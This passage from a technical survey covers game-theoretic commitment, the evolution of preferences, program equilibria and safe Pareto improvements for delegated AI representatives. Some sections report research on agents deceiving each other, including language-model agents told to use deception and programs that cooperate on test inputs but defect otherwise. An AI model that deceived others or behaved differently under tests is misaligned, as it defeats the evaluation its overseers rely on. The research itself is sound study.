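*What to Maximize If You Must* mentions several ways preferences can spread. Successful people may have more children who inherit their preferences, may be imitated in how they decide, or may take part in a growing share of interactions. As described earlier, some amount of almost any distortion benefits a player in almost every game. The paper proves that selection therefore won't bring the population to pure payoff maximisation.

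The theorem has several conditions:

- Players see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.
- Actions vary continuously, payoffs are smooth, and the equilibrium is in pure strategies and away from the edge of the possible range.
- Each distortion comes in degrees, positive and negative, with zero meaning that the player maximises its material payoff, and the population initially contains every degree.
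- Types with higher average payoffs always grow faster than types with lower ones.

Even then, the theorem doesn't determine which distortions survive. A little spite will usually hurt a player in a game where a little altruism helps. The theorem doesn't cover the robot game, because each player has only two actions. With so few actions, a weak taste for refraining may not change anybody's play, and then selection can't favour it.

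For one family of games, *What to Maximize If You Must* gives the exact bias on which the population settles. The earlier example of price competition, where each firm sold 12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ units and had no costs, belongs to this family. In that example, the formula implies that firms will act as if each unit cost 6/11 more than it does. Rational owners chose the same fee when they wrote their managers' contracts. Selection can therefore lead to the same objectives as deliberate commitment, without anyone working out the strategy.

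### When selection can choose from all preferences

Some of these results depend on which preferences are available. In the quantity game, two firms whose managers like sales as well as profit make 4.8 units each and earn 11.52 each, while they would earn 18 each if they made 3 units each. If managers' preferences can differ only in how much they like sales, neither firm would earn more if its manager alone liked sales more or less. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed every possible preference in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) and reached a very different conclusion.

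They studied symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, in a large population that matches at random. When players see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if everybody used it, because newcomers can recognise each other. Suppose a few managers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so that any behaviour suits them. They make 4.8 units against the established firms, earning 11.52 like everybody else, and 3 units against each other, earning 18, so they spread. The difference between the two results resembles the one between simple contracts, which trapped both owners in an inefficient outcome, and unrestricted contracts, which could support the efficient one.

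*What to Maximize If You Must* and Dekel and colleagues both assume that agents always play an equilibrium given their preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises this assumption for artificially restricting the available strategies. An agent could instead follow a rule that makes it act like the proud responder without having any pride. If that rule fools others or commits the agent as well as real pride does, selection would not favour the preference over the rule. The paper's title suggests a possible advantage of the preference, which is that a single preference that works in many games may be simpler, and so use fewer resources, than a separate rule for each game.

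### Hidden preferences

A distorted preference helps much less when nobody can see it. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (2001) consider a population in which people match at random to play a game, and selection acts on the material payoffs their actions earn. They prove that if preferences are unobservable, the overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. Otherwise, somebody could earn more by acting differently, and opponents wouldn't respond because they couldn't see the difference.

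In the robot game, restraint can therefore spread only if it is visible. If it is hidden, robots that steal earn more than robots that refrain while player 2's robots leave access open, so stealing spreads until player 2's robots start controlling access.

The result restricts how people act more than what they want. Suppose proposers in the $6 game can't tell which responders are proud. As with the hidden contracts earlier, a low offer earns a proposer more only if more than a fifth of responders would accept it. If at least four fifths are proud, proposers offer everyone $5, and pride costs nothing because nobody has to act on it. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is fragile. If proposers make a low offer by mistake 2% of the time, a proud responder earns $4.90 on average and one without pride earns $4.92. Pride slowly declines, and once fewer than four fifths of responders have it, proposers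 switch to low offers and pride declines quickly. Selection erodes a threat that occasionally fails to deter, much as the leader's reasoning did.

Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001) that caring only about one's own material payoff is stable in a wide range of environments when players form small groups at random from a large population and don't know each other's preferences. The groups have to be small compared with the population. If a few groups made up nearly the whole population, a player could lose money by harming the others in its group and still gain relative to the average.

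### Preferences that others sometimes see

In most real cases, preferences are partly visible, and Dekel and colleagues studied such cases. In Myerson's game, two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each. When a friendly person meets an aggressive one, the friendly person gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. If preferences are hidden, a population of aggressive people is stable, because aggression is the only best response to aggression.

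Now let each player see the other's preferences with probability p, independently. A few newcomers with no preference between outcomes are friendly when they recognise another newcomer and aggressive otherwise. When two of them meet, each gets on average

50p² + 40p(1 − p) + 20(1 − p)² = 20 + 30p².

Against everybody else they are aggressive and get 20, the same as the established population. So they do better for any p above zero, and mutual aggression is no longer stable. With p = 0.01, their advantage when they meet each other is only 0.003, and they rarely meet at first, so selection would take a very long time to act on it. Otherwise, Dekel and colleagues find that the conclusions for full visibility and for no visibility still hold under small departures from those conditions, at least when the outcome doesn't involve randomising.

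*A note on evolution of preferences* shows that this surprise depends on the kind of information players get. In Dekel and colleagues' model, a player rarely learns anything, but what it learns is certain. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one where each player would lose by changing its action) is stable, however often the signal arrives. Myerson's game suggests why. When newcomers are rare, nearly everybody who appears to be one is really an aggressive member of the established population. Being friendly to these aggressive players earns 0 instead of 20, and these losses outweigh the occasional gain from meeting a real newcomer.

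### Who meets whom

The models so far assume that opponents meet at random. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull dropped this assumption but kept preferences hidden. They let σ be the probability that someone with a very rare type of preference meets another person of that type. σ is 0 with random matching in a large population, and higher when people mostly deal with relatives or neighbours, whom they may also have got their preferences from.

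Alger and Weibull studied symmetric two-player interactions and allowed a very wide range of preferences. They found that selection favours people who maximise

(1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the other does y. The second term is what a person would earn if the other did the same as she does. Under some technical conditions (including a unique best choice for such a person), these preferences are stable, and any preferences that would lead to different behaviour are not.

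In the quantity game, firms with these preferences make 12/(3 + σ) units each.

| σ | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random matching) | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 3.69 | 17.04 |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 17.63 |
| 1 (always meets its own type) | 3 | 18 |

Visible preferences of the simple kind made these firms more aggressive than profit maximisers, but hidden preferences with some sorting make them less aggressive. In the table, a firm that holds back does well only because it is more likely to meet others that hold back. The gain doesn't come from commitment, because rivals can't see the firm's preferences and so aren't influenced by them. An agent therefore can't get this benefit by announcing a new objective, unless the change also affects whom it meets.

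People often choose their partners, which can make σ depend on preferences as well. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, model people who first match according to their preferences and then interact. The stable preferences combine a liking for one's own type with a concern for efficiency, and people who have them match with each other. Visible preferences matter again here, but mainly because they help people attract the right partners.

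### When some agents can deceive

An agent that benefits when others see its preference would also benefit from being able to fake one. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, 2019) models how preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each individual has a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sometimes deceives the other about its preferences and intentions. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences.

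Heller and Mohlin find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable, as with full visibility. But under some further mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of being able to deceive divided by the fraction of attempts that work. Suppose cooperation brings 50 each and a player who secretly defects gets 60, a gain of 10. If the sophistication needed to deceive costs 3 and deception works a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 12 and cooperation survives. If the sophistication costs only 2, the effective cost is 8 and deceivers invade.

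## Making the change depend on the other player's change

Some changes of objective help a player only if the other player changes too. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If player 1 adopts an objective that makes it cooperate no matter what, player 2 has no reason to change its own objective. It defects and gets 5, and player 1 gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. Player 1 needs a commitment that makes it cooperate only with a player that has also changed its objective.

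### Preferences that carry the condition

In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), Amartya Sen described two sets of preferences that could lead people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. People with one set, "other-regarding" preferences, like mutual cooperation best and being the only cooperator second best, so they cooperate whatever the other person does. In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), MacIntosh explains why a player shouldn't adopt these preferences. An opponent who hasn't adopted them can exploit a player who has, and if the opponent has adopted them, the player would do better to keep its original preferences and exploit the opponent.

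Sen's second set, "assurance" preferences, ranks mutual cooperation first, defecting on a cooperator second, mutual defection third and being the only cooperator last. A player can adopt such an objective by keeping its original payoffs except that defecting on a cooperator counts as 2 instead of 5. If both players do this, their representatives face this game:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
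|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defecting scores 2 instead of 3 under the new objective. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperating scores 0 instead of 1. If only player 1 adopts the new objective, defecting still dominates for player 2, so player 1's best response is also to defect, and both get 1, as before.

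Adopting the objective is therefore safe for player 1, who loses nothing if player 2 doesn't change. If both change, there are three equilibria. Measured by their original objectives, the players get 3 each in one, 1 each in another, and 2.25 each in the third, where each cooperates half the time.

The safety depends on player 1 ranking defection on a cooperator above mutual defection. With assurance preferences, defecting is always worth at least 1 to player 1, so it cooperates only when it expects at least 1 from cooperating. Both of its objectives give the same payoffs for cooperating, so that expectation also holds under its original objective. If defecting on a cooperator counted as 0 instead, player 1 would cooperate with anyone who cooperated more than a quarter of the time. An opponent who cooperated just over a quarter of the time would get nearly 4.5, and player 1 would get about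 0.75, less than if it had never changed.

Even assurance preferences leave an agent open to some exploitation if its opponent can adopt an objective that makes the opponent cooperate only part of the time.

| Value player 1 now gives to defecting on a cooperator | Chance of cooperation player 1 needs to expect before it cooperates | Most such an opponent can get |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 91% | 3.18 |
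| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 1.1 | 34% | 4.31 |

A player who keeps this value close to 3 is hard to exploit, but cooperates only when it is very confident in the other player. Raub (1990), in *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations*, studies games where any number of players choose the preferences they will act on. He finds that, under rather general conditions, everyone choosing a generalised form of assurance preferences is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount by choosing differently.

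Assurance preferences don't settle which equilibrium the players will reach. As MacIntosh points out, preferring that both cooperate isn't the same as preferring to cooperate whatever the other does, so two such players who choose in secret may both defect. If the choices are public and player 1 moves first, both will cooperate. Only player 2 then needs assurance preferences, since player 1 will get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

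MacIntosh proposes a more elaborate ordering that depends on the other player's preferences as well as its actions. A player with this ordering defects on unconditional cooperators, for a payoff of 5 instead of 3, and cooperates with players whose preferences are like its own. He argues that two such players will cooperate even in secret. But a player with this ordering also defects on anybody who will probably defect, so if each expects the other to defect, both still will.

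### Programs that compare themselves

A player can also put the condition in the commitment itself. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. Both players submitting it is therefore an equilibrium, even though they meet only once and neither has changed what it wants. Unlike two players with assurance preferences, two players who have submitted this program can't end up defecting. But players may not reach this equilibrium, because both submitting a program that always defects is also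 an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to every finite game. Each player has a threat point, which is the most it can get when the others choose their strategies to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. Under his folk theorem, program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing strategies, possibly random ones, as long as each player gets at least its threat point.

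To prove it, he writes one program for everybody to submit. The program lists each player's part in the target outcome and the strategies the others would use to hold that player to its threat point. If all the submitted programs match, each plays its part. If one differs, the others hold the player who submitted it to its threat point, so that player can't gain by deviating. With two players, it is easy to see why no equilibrium can give a player less than its threat point. The player could submit a program that ignores the other player's program and plays the strategy that guarantees that amount.

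Like the folk theorem for observable contracts, this result predicts very little. For example, the programs could let player 1 defect 30% of the time while player 2 always cooperates, giving player 1 an average of 3.6 and player 2 an average of 2.1. Player 2 would still prefer this to getting 1. But if the players each submit a program in their own favour, the programs don't match, and both get 1.

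*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for two players with a more general kind of conditional commitment. Such commitments can become circular. If one player promises to copy the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. If both promise to copy, every matching pair keeps them, so the promises don't determine which pair the players choose. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each player choose a commitment device and letting the two devices together determine the players' actions. A single set of simple devices is enough for every payoff combination the theorem allows. The commitments are also voluntary, because each player can still play the original game without one.

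Their theorem covers outcomes that the players reach by randomising together, while Tennenholtz's covers only separate randomisation, as *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* points out. Suppose two friends can meet at either of two cafés. If they meet, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and the café determines who gets 2. If they miss each other, both get nothing. If they pick the café with a shared coin toss, each gets 1.5 on average. If they toss separate coins, they miss each other half the time and each averages 0.75.

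Conditional commitments don't require software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, the working-paper version of this research, gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. If every seller makes this promise, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for each of them. A legal contract is another example, because each party's obligations depend on the other also signing.

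### Recognising a program written differently

Requiring the two programs to match exactly is fragile. Two players may both intend to cooperate with anyone who would cooperate in return, but if one writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, both programs will defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes. Even an extra space in one program would make both defect. The players must therefore agree on the exact text in advance, which is difficult if they have never met.

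*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to what its opponent does instead of how its opponent is written. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result. If both players submit this program, each runs the other in a chain of simulations until one run cooperates immediately, and all the earlier runs copy it. With ε at 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average.

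A program that always defects averages 1.2 against this one when ε is 5%, since it gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, while cooperating would get it 3. With these payoffs, no program can do better than by cooperating if ε is at most one third.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a more general version as simulating a repeated game, where each simulation stands for an earlier round. With more than two players, the programs might never finish. In a three-player game, for example, each program would have to run two others, each of which would usually run two more, so the number of simulations would tend to grow.

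Another approach relies on proof. A program known as FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument that they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
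2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P is true.
3. The proof system can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement. So it proves P, and both FairBots cooperate.

The argument assumes that FairBot can search without a time limit. A real program has to stop at some point, but the 2016 paper on Löb's theorem proves a version of the argument for programs with limited searches. Programs that follow the same principle of fairness can cooperate even if their code differs.

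Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that if one player submits the simulating program and the other a proof-based one, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. So players don't have to agree on a method in advance.

They do have to be careful about what their programs do when a search fails. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other. In their proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never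 cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. So DupocBot defects and gets 5, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This result settles an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it with the proof checker Lean.

### How much the other side has to see

Real players often know only part of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. If both players can do this, program games achieve nothing new. When players don't randomise over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

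Testing a program may not solve this problem. If the opponent only sees how the program behaves on certain test inputs, the player can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Tests help only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

The methods described so far require different kinds of access to the other player. Exact matching requires the other program's text, but nobody has to understand it. The simulating program must be able to run its opponent. A proof-based program needs its opponent's code in a form that its proof system can reason about. Players with assurance preferences don't need to read code, but each must know the other's objective and predict how the other will act on it.

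### Conditioning an objective or an action

These methods also differ in how much the players must work out beforehand. Tennenholtz's program for n players contains n² strategies, and someone must choose the target outcome and work out the punishments. A player can avoid much of this work by making its representative's objective depend on the other side's and letting the representative choose how to act.

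Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two countries that both want the same stretch of desert. Each country lets a representative decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. If both are armed, the payoffs are:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If only one country is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Raising an army is therefore dominant, and war is possible.

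The countries could make a conditional commitment to refrain, which would give them 1 each. Whether this is an improvement depends on what their representatives would otherwise have done. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country would have averaged 0.75, so both would gain. But if country 1's representative would have won the desert without a fight, country 1 would lose 1 by refraining. The countries may have appointed representatives because they can't predict which of these would happen.

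The countries can instead make a conditional change to their representatives' objectives. Each country tells its representative not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as being as bad as war. The representatives still decide who demands the desert. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because if country 1 disarmed unconditionally, country 2 could send its army and country 1 would get −5.

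Country 1 must therefore be able to read the instruction country 2 gives its representative, and trust that the representative will follow it. It doesn't have to know how the representative will reason about the game.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that when complexity reduces fitness, selection favours a simple fixed action in a single game, but an adopted objective can be stable across many games.

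Most work on conditional commitments assumes that players know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend it to players with private information, who can commit to revealing what they know if the others do too. They prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which the outcome is efficient even when judged with all the information known.

### Language models that write and read programs

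Until recently, researchers mostly studied program games by analysing programs that people had written. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read such programs and write their own.

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperated. Names such as "Tit for Tat" could reveal the answer, so they also tested versions without comments or meaningful class names, and versions with every name scrambled. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of the models.

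| | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering directly** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models clearly followed the logic of the code, though they still misread about one program in eight, and more when the names were scrambled. Newer models may do better. But judging an opponent's program may be harder than this test, because the strategies came from a library and their authors weren't trying to deceive a reader. The models also had to predict how each strategy would treat an unconditional cooperator, which is easier than predicting how it would treat a program that was reading it.

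For the writing test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play ten rounds of a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program could read its opponent's code while it ran. After each match, the agents saw each other's programs and wrote new ones, for ten matches in all. The researchers repeated this series ten times for each pairing. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

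The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first match, and much less after that. The agents kept adapting to their opponents, mostly by rewriting their programs between matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simpler programs resembling tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Since each match had ten rounds, a program could respond to its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about whether language models would cooperate in a single round, where Tennenholtz's program has to rely on the other program's text.

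All three types of agent did best against the cooperative ones, which the other two types moderately exploited. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents that simply maximised their payoff replaced both other types.

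## Comparing outcomes when the objectives differ

The two countries disputing a desert can tell their representatives to treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as war. Before they do, each will want to know whether this would leave it better off, by its original objective, than having the representatives play the original game. This was easy to check in most of the earlier examples, because each game had one predictable outcome and we only had to ask whether one player gained. Without those conditions, it can be hard to say what "better off" means.

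### Scores and outcomes

A representative's score under its adopted objective doesn't show how well its principal has done. In the quantity game, when both owners reduce the weight on profit from 1 to 0.2, each manager's score rises from 16 to 23.04 while each firm's profit falls from 16 to 11.52. An owner who judged the contracts by the managers' scores would wrongly conclude that they had helped both firms.

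She has to judge the outcome by her original objective instead, so that objective must cover the outcomes of both games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mostly consider new games whose outcomes are already possible in the original game, so the original utilities still apply. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* assumes that each player is the same person or organisation in every game, with utilities that are comparable between games.

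### Adding up gains and losses

When a change helps one player and hurts another, whether the sum of their utilities rises or falls can depend on how each player's utilities are scaled. In the robot game, a bonus of 1.9 for refraining raises player 1's expected payoff from 1 to 4.74 and lowers player 2's from 2 to 1.6, so the total rises from 3 to 6.34. If all of player 2's utilities were multiplied by 10, its preferences would be the same, but the total would fall from 21 to 20.74.

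The total utility is meaningful if utility is transferable, which requires that the players can pay each other in something they both value at a constant rate. Player 1 could then pay player 2 half a unit, leaving them with 4.24 and 2.1, and both would gain. Without that assumption, we can still check whether a change is a Pareto improvement, because this only compares each player's own utility before and after the change.

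Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, do add up utilities, because they study how well a group of machines serves a group of people. Each person (the principal) delegates to one machine (the agent), and the agents play a game. To compare an agent's utility function with its principal's, they shift each function by a constant, such as its average over all outcomes, and then divide it by a measure of its size. Two functions become identical after this step exactly when they represent the same preferences. The agent's alignment with its principal is

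1 − ½ × (the distance between the two normalised functions),

which is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.

In the robot game, a representative with the bonus of 3 has an alignment of about 0.69 with player 1, measured by straight-line distance with every outcome weighted equally. It earns player 1 a payoff of 4, while a perfectly aligned representative would steal and earn player 1 a payoff of 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the principals' welfare loss, which falls as alignment improves. The robot game is consistent with this result because a badly aligned agent can still do well under a looser limit. Their analysis leaves out how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, and player 1's gain comes from that response.

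Perfect alignment doesn't guarantee the highest total utility for the principals either. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If both take the same route, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The cars' total is highest, at 8, when they take different routes, whichever car takes the motorway. Suppose each passenger has the same preferences as their car, but passenger 2's utilities are ten times as large. The passengers' total is then 62 if passenger 2 gets the motorway and 26 if passenger 1 does, but the cars have no reason to prefer the first arrangement. If agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, both individually and as a group, Sourbut and colleagues can guarantee only a Pareto-optimal outcome for the principals. To guarantee the highest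 total, they also assume that the ratio between the size of a principal's utilities and the size of its agent's is the same for every pair.

They measure cooperation between the agents separately. If each car pursues its own utility, both take the motorway, because it is better for each whatever the other does, and each gets 3. Together they can average at most 4. The cars' collective capability is the share of the gap between 3 and 4 that they close, so it is 0.5 if they take different routes half the time and both take the motorway otherwise. Collective alignment measures how close the cars' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the total.

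### When nobody can say what would have happened

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* uses a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves. In this version, Player 2 can also concede.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so we can ignore Concede. The remaining game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected payoff of about 2.67.

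Suppose somebody offers the players a settlement of 3 each. Both would gain compared with the mixed equilibrium, but player 1 would lose 2 compared with an equilibrium in which player 1 dares and player 2 swerves. We therefore can't judge the settlement against the original game without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call this problem "unsolved and probably unsolvable".

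The players may have their own beliefs about what would happen, but these beliefs can conflict. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of getting 5 and a 20% chance of getting 1, each expects 4.2 and will refuse a settlement of 3. Even if they can pay each other, no agreement will satisfy them both, because together they expect 8.4 and no outcome is worth more than 8 to them in total. Asking them what they believe may not help, since a player trying to get better terms can claim that it will dare when it privately expects to swerve.

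A common way to compare games with several equilibria is to compare their worst equilibria, or their best. Suppose the players could replace Chicken with this game, where the payoffs are again in terms of their original objectives:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

(They can do this by treating "dare" and "swerve" as mere labels and agreeing beforehand what each pair of labels leads to. If player 1 picks "dare" and player 2 picks "swerve", for example, player 2 concedes in the original game and player 1 pays it 3 out of the 8.)

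If one player dares and the other swerves, the one that swerves now gets 3 instead of 1, and the one that dares still gets 5. Every cell is at least as good for both players as it was before. But a player who would have dared successfully in the old game and would swerve in the new one gets 3 instead of 5. To call the new game an improvement, we need some reason to think the players would act the same way in both.

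### Linking the play of two games

Oesterheld and Conitzer's method for delegated games starts from such links. Let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives would reach if they played the game G. The principals don't know Π(G) and don't need to assign probabilities to its possible values. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

An outcome correspondence Φ assigns to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of another game G′. We write G ~Φ G′ if it is certain that

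Π(G′) ∈ Φ(Π(G)).

If the representatives would reach outcome o in G, then in G′ they would reach an outcome in the set Φ(o). If Φ(o) contains a single outcome, o determines exactly what happens in G′. If it contains every outcome of G′, the correspondence is true but uninformative. If it is empty, the representatives will never reach o in G.

We can derive new correspondences from old ones:

- **Symmetry.** If G ~Φ G′, then G′ ~Φ⁻¹ G, where Φ⁻¹ assigns to each outcome of G′ all the outcomes of G that could go with it.
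- **Transitivity.** If G ~Φ G′ and G′ ~Ψ G″, then applying Φ and then Ψ gives a correspondence from G to G″. The outcome of G limits the possible outcomes of G′, and each of these limits the possible outcomes of G″.
- **Loosening.** A correspondence stays true if we add outcomes to its sets.

A new game Gˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if it is certain that uᵢ(Π(Gˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i. Here uᵢ is player i's original utility function, even if the representatives play Gˢ under different ones. The improvement is strict if at least one player also has a positive probability of doing better.

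A correspondence from G to Gˢ is Pareto-improving if it maps each outcome of G only to outcomes that are at least as good for every player. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Gˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if and only if such a correspondence exists.

To prove the "if" part, suppose Φ is such a correspondence and the representatives would reach the outcome a in G. Their outcome in Gˢ is certain to be in Φ(a), and every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every player, so no player ends up worse off.

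For the "only if" part, suppose Gˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on G. Let Φ(a) be the set of outcomes of Gˢ that are at least as good as a for every player. Since Gˢ is a safe improvement, whenever the representatives would reach a in G, their outcome in Gˢ is certain to be in Φ(a). Φ is therefore a correspondence from G to Gˢ, and it is Pareto-improving by construction.

The "only if" part nearly restates the definition, so the theorem can't show that any particular game is safe. Showing that requires assumptions about how representatives behave.

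If we can assume that the players would choose the same labels in both versions of Chicken, the new game is a safe Pareto improvement. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so a player who expected 4.2 from the old game expects 4.6 from the new one. Both players therefore prefer the new game, even though each is confident of winning and at least one of them is wrong.

Safety can also rule out changes that both players would like on average. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the representatives would reach one of two equilibria, which give players 1 and 2 either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4. A pair of strictly dominated actions would give each player 3. If the two equilibria are equally likely, each player expects 2, so both would gain 1 on average if the representatives always played the dominated pair. But the player who would have got 4 loses 1, so the change isn't safe. A safe improvement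 has to leave that player with at least 4, and the only feasible way to do that gives the other player 0.

### Removing dominated actions

Oesterheld and Conitzer's first assumption is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing one from the game doesn't affect what they do. This let us ignore Concede in Chicken. By transitivity, we can remove dominated actions one after another, including those that become dominated only after others are removed.

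The assumption is standard in game theory, and no Nash equilibrium uses an action that this process removes. But it depends on representatives playing the game once, without making further commitments or delegating again. For instance, the programs that cooperate after reading each other's code play a strictly dominated action in the prisoner's dilemma. People also cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments, so the assumption may fail for human representatives who care about more than the payoffs in their contracts.

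It would be useful to remove weakly dominated actions too. An action is weakly dominated if some other action is never worse and sometimes better. But if we made the same assumption about these, it could contradict itself, as this game shows:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we remove T first, R weakly dominates L for player 2, so we remove L and conclude that player 2 will play R. If we remove B first, L weakly dominates R, and we conclude that player 2 will play L. With strict dominance, the order of removal does not affect the result.

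Some other kinds of removal are consistent but need looser correspondences. If two actions always give both players the same payoffs, we can plausibly delete one of them, but we can't conclude that the representative would never have played it, so the correspondence has to map both actions to the one that remains.

### Playing isomorphic games alike

The second assumption is that if two isomorphic games have no strictly dominated actions, representatives play them the same way under some isomorphism.

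The assumption uses the word "some" because games like rock-paper-scissors are isomorphic to themselves in more than one way. For example, relabelling rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock gives the same game. If the assumption held for every isomorphism, a representative that played rock would also have to play paper in the same game.

The players may not know which isomorphism their representatives will use, but this doesn't affect safety, because if one isomorphism from G to Gˢ is Pareto-improving, all of them are. Any other isomorphism is equivalent to mapping G to itself and then applying the first one. Mapping G to itself takes each outcome to one with the same utilities, because each player's best and worst values must stay the same. The first isomorphism then makes every outcome at least as good for each player.

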